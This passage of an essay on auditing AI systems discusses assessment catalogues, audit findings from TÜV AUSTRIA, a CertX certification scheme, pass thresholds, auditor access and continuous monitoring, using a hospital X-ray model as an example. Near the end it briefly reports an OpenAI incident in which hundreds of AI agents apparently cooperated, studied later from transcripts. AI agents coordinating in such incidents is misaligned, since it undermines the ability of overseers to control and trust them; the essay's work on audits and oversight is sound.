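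Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue comprehensive but slow to use, with some questions that nearly repeated others and little guidance on how to answer them. Of its 56 measures, 18 call for a test, so their criticism that it focuses exclusively on documentation and never directly addresses code is slightly too harsh. But the evidence for those measures is a test report, which is also a document. The developer can run the test and the auditor can read the report, so an audit can follow the catalogue without the auditor ever accessing the system. This helps companies with trade secrets, which may be able to get certified without showing anyone their code.

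### What TÜV AUSTRIA finds in its audits

TÜV AUSTRIA has audited several AI systems in production. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from this work, and many of them concern the three controls:

- Developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant it for the whole of Europe.
- They defined the application domain without the technical details of how the data are recorded. In the hospital, this would mean leaving out the settings of the X-ray machines.
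- They imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images, so neither the training nor the tests covered the real conditions.
- They ignored the risk of attacks by users.
- They failed to detect drift after the system went into service.
- They used explanations of a prediction to show users how far to trust it, where they should have estimated its uncertainty.

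The last mistake is easy to make because explanations look convincing. A coloured map may show that the hospital's model based its "routine" label on the lungs, the right part of the image, but not how often the model is wrong about images like this one.

Developers also failed to test input checks separately. Suppose 100 unsuitable X-rays arrive in a month and 95 of them reach a radiologist. The 80% confidence rule might catch 92 of these by itself, and the input check only three more. If the vendor then recalibrates the model and the confidence rule catches only 60, the hospital does not know how many of the other 40 the input check will stop.

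This list is some evidence that the audits weren't superficial, since the auditors evidently looked closely enough to find faults in areas the developers had neglected. But Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how often each mistake occurred, so missing drift controls could be a problem in most of the audits or in only two. A company that sells audits also has an interest in showing that audits find problems.

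### A scheme with 260 means of compliance

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme they are developing with the Swiss certifier CertX. They derived its objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidelines. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be processes, documents or technical methods.

| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
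|---|---:|---:|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 139 | 260 |

The reliability part covers ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs, inputs from outside the application domain, and uncertainty. The team identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for assessing reliability, and selected 35 metrics and 50 methods to try out. This part is far more technical than a questionnaire. The scheme has few cybersecurity objectives, but it isn't necessarily weak in that area, because one objective can require a lot of work and the reliability part also covers adversarial attacks.

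A developer can still meet part of the scheme with documents alone. One of the two example objectives Forster and colleagues give is to define performance metrics. A developer meets it by choosing suitable metrics, defining the expected performance and justifying the choice. None of these steps requires the system to achieve the expected performance, so another objective has to require it.

The team tried its methods on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. It believes this shows the scheme is effective, but it publishes no calibration error, detection rate or false alarm rate for either system. Without such figures, or an example of a bad system that the scheme rejected, readers can conclude only that the tests can be run.

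### Are there no measures, or no pass marks?

One explanation for shallow audits is that nobody has agreed what to measure. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications for ways to evaluate AI systems against the expert group's seven requirements. They found many metrics for fairness, some for robustness and safety, a handful for privacy and transparency, and none for human oversight, societal well-being or accountability, which includes auditability. The methods proposed for assessing traceability mostly check whether a mechanism for it exists.

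This explanation works better for logging than for uncertainty estimates or input detection. The survey's search terms included "fairness", "bias" and "trust" but not "uncertainty" or "calibration", so the survey could easily have missed work on the last two. Researchers have had measures of calibration and detection for years, even if they disagree about which is best. Logging could have a measure too, such as how many of 50 randomly drawn cases an auditor can reconstruct from the log alone.

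A lack of pass marks is a more serious problem. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, a shorter account of the RIOT attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) explain that they applied no fairness metrics because the documentation defined neither fairness nor the groups to compare. An auditor who finds no target for calibration may skip the calibration test for the same reason.

The best reply is that a universal pass mark would be wrong, since the right threshold depends on the use. The hospital's fallback shows this. If the radiologist would catch the error, sending her an image is worthwhile when

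(1 − c) · H > R,

where c is the calibrated confidence, H the harm from a wrong label that nobody catches, and R the cost of interrupting her. The threshold is therefore 1 − R/H. At 80%, the hospital is implicitly treating a wrong label as only five times as bad as an interruption. If it thinks a wrong label is 50 times as bad, the threshold should be 98%. In the art installation, a wrong label does so little harm that no threshold may be needed.

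McCormack and Bendechache conclude that regulators in each sector should help develop metrics and acceptable thresholds for particular uses. That would help auditors reach comparable verdicts. But the lack of a threshold doesn't justify skipping the measurement. An auditor can report that stated confidence is 9 percentage points too high, and the hospital can then decide whether that is acceptable.

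### Test data for the unexpected

Auditors can't collect examples of every input nobody has thought of, so a detector's overall performance will remain partly unknown. TÜV AUSTRIA's clients used filters, which suggests that even foreseeable conditions can be expensive to photograph.

However, auditors often have more test data than people realise. One of EmoPy's two training collections, FER2013, has over 35,000 pictures of seven emotions. The four emotions in the assumed RIOT system account for 20,274 of them, which leaves roughly 15,000 pictures of expressions the system has no label for. If a viewer smiles at the riot, the network still has to output anger, fear, calm or surprise. The auditor could have fed the assumed model a few hundred of these pictures and checked whether its confidence fell.

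These pictures wouldn't cover a viewer in a mask or two faces in one image. But an audit that tests only the obvious unsuitable inputs is much better than one that tests none, as long as the report lists the inputs tested.

### Access to the system and its records

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer or operator lets them use.

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the vendor planned the control, and what the vendor's own tests found |
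| A test copy that shows labels and confidence | Calibration, detection of unsuitable inputs, false alarms and simpler attacks |
| The model's parameters | How the control withstands an attacker who knows everything about it |
| The operating log and stored inputs | Whether records are complete, whether inputs have drifted and what staff did |

The RIOT attempt shows that open code isn't enough for an audit. The researchers could read all of EmoPy's source code, but they didn't know which trained model the installation used. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers got a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit.

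Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A model's parameters are valuable and could help an attacker design attacks, and a hospital's log contains patient data. But an auditor doesn't need the parameters to measure calibration or to test how the model handles a toddler's X-ray. The vendor can provide a test copy, and the hospital can let the auditor inspect selected log entries on site. Limited access is therefore a much better explanation for weak attack tests than for missing calibration results.

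### Expertise and cost

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) state in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that there are too few auditors and too little time to check AI systems as fast as organisations deploy them. They don't count the auditors, but the claim is plausible because the work requires statistics, security and knowledge of the field. Autischer and colleagues report that public audit offices from five European countries, which wrote their own catalogue for machine learning, also stress the need for specialised skills.

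Some of the most useful tests require little AI expertise, though. Anyone who can operate the hospital's software can submit a side-view X-ray to a test copy. A calibration test mainly requires radiologists to supply correct labels and a statistician to do the rest. Attack tests do require AI expertise, because almost any defence will look good against an inexperienced attacker.

Producing test results and documents costs money. If two radiologists each spend three minutes per image on 400 test images, labelling takes 40 hours of expensive work. Documents also take time. The scheme of Forster and colleagues has 260 means of compliance, so a developer would spend 260 hours on them if each took one hour. Forster and colleagues also considered running time and computing costs when they selected methods to try.

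The developer's staff can write documents, whereas a clinical test takes doctors away from patients. This probably makes documents more attractive even when they save no hours overall. A hospital could reduce the burden on doctors by labelling a random sample of ordinary cases throughout the year and letting the auditor use it, as long as the vendor never sees the images.

### Who pays the auditor

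A company that pays for its own audit can choose an auditor who asks easy questions, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason not to be too thorough. A document review is also safer for both than a test with an unpredictable result.

The accounts of catalogues in use provide little evidence of how much this matters. In the RIOT attempt, the researchers had public research funding and no client, and they refused to certify the system. Their independence may explain the refusal, but they also had unusually poor documentation to work from, so a paid auditor might have refused too. TÜV AUSTRIA's list shows that a commercial auditor can find serious faults, but not whether any client got a certificate without correcting them.

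Having clients pay their auditors is tolerable if outsiders can check the work. TÜV AUSTRIA's audits are difficult to check because the company has published a description of its catalogue but not the full text. Publishing the questions, the test results and the reasons for each target would make a lenient audit easier to spot. Alternatively, the buyer or a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the vendor.

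### Late standards and lists that count controls

The European standards on accuracy and robustness are still unfinished, which has clearly made auditing harder. Forster and colleagues had to assemble their requirements from 38 documents, partly because many of the relevant standards weren't ready. The delay mainly explains why two auditors may run different tests and reach different verdicts. It doesn't explain why an auditor would skip a test altogether, since the German catalogue already included tests of uncertainty and unsuitable inputs in 2021.

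Checklists that give credit just for having a control seem to explain more. If the question is "Does the system have an input check?", the answer is the same for a good check and for one that misses every toddler. A developer could spend a month improving the check and gain nothing in the audit, but might gain a point by adding another weak check in a day.

These checklists are cheap and catch controls that are missing entirely. In the RIOT case, a document review was enough to reveal that nobody had defined fairness. Numbers can also mislead. According to Autischer and colleagues, the public audit offices warn that developers may concentrate on numerical metrics and neglect compliance and fairness. McCormack and Bendechache relay a similar warning that developers could game a system to reach the desired metrics. It therefore makes sense to start with a checklist, but a completed checklist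 looks like a finished audit, and the money may have run out by then.

### Continuous assurance

Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing audit frameworks and concluded that these rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents require. They propose replacing occasional audits with constant automated checks, as many security teams have done for computer networks. Their framework breaks a legal requirement into specific claims, links each claim to a control, and uses software tools to collect evidence on whether the control works. It records each result as a success or failure and combines the results into an assessment of the whole system or organisation.

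They then gave their own framework Level 4, or "posture-ready", on the same benchmark. This rating isn't very informative, because they designed both. They also applied the framework to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, using the Australian government's AI guardrails as the requirements. This shows how to connect requirements to evidence, but not that doing so prevents failures.

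In the hospital, software could check every hour whether the threshold is still 80%, whether the certified model version is running and whether every X-ray has a log entry. These checks would have revealed an engineer's threshold change the same day instead of three months later. They can't reveal poor calibration, because measuring calibration requires correct labels. A pass-or-fail result can also hide a decline. If the permitted calibration gap is 10 points, a system whose gap grows from 4 points in January to 9 in June passes both times.

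Forster and colleagues have built an automated pipeline that retrains and tests a model whenever someone changes its code or data. This is a good way to catch a fault before it reaches patients, but it doesn't automatically renew the model's certificate. Each new version needs its own statistical test, and the limit on false passes has to cover all of those tests together.

Suppose the hospital's vendor releases twelve versions a year and tests each on 200 new images, with a required accuracy of 90%. If the auditor divides the usual 5% limit on false passes among the twelve tests, a good version with a true accuracy of 94% will pass only 23% of the time, compared with 58% for a single test. To raise that pass rate to about 90%, the vendor needs roughly 750 labelled images per version, or 9,000 a year. Continuous assurance therefore makes simple checks more frequent, but thorough tests still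 require many labelled images.

### Test laboratories and deeper access

An accredited test laboratory could address several of the causes. It could keep a collection of X-rays that no vendor has seen, employ people who know how to attack a detector, and spread the cost over many clients. Vendors would also find it harder to shop around for an easy test if every laboratory used the same procedure.

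Accreditation would show that a laboratory is competent to carry out a test, but someone still has to decide which result is good enough. The laboratory's images would also come from other hospitals, so a vendor could pass there and fail on this hospital's bedside images. The laboratory also couldn't check whether the radiologist on duty sees an alert at night, so the hospital would still need a smaller test of its own. The accredited schemes of 2025 mostly covered management practices or single aspects of performance, so they probably offer little experience with all three controls together.

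When OpenAI let outside researchers examine transcripts of its agents, they learned things that a document review could hardly have revealed. They worked out how hundreds of agents had cooperated and reached a different conclusion from the company about the motive. But OpenAI granted this access after a serious incident and set the limits itself. A hospital can do better by writing access into the contract before it buys, when the vendor still wants the sale. The contract could require a test copy with confidence scores, permission for an auditor to attack that copy, and a log that the hospital can export.

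Autischer and colleagues suggest a more modest change: keeping the German catalogue and adding technical checkpoints from other catalogues. The most useful checkpoints would require the auditor to run the system before continuing. For the art installation, the auditor could have compared the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled faces, shown it smiling people, and tried to work out from the log why one visitor saw a particular ending. These checks might have taken a few days and would have given the audit at least one result for each of the three controls.
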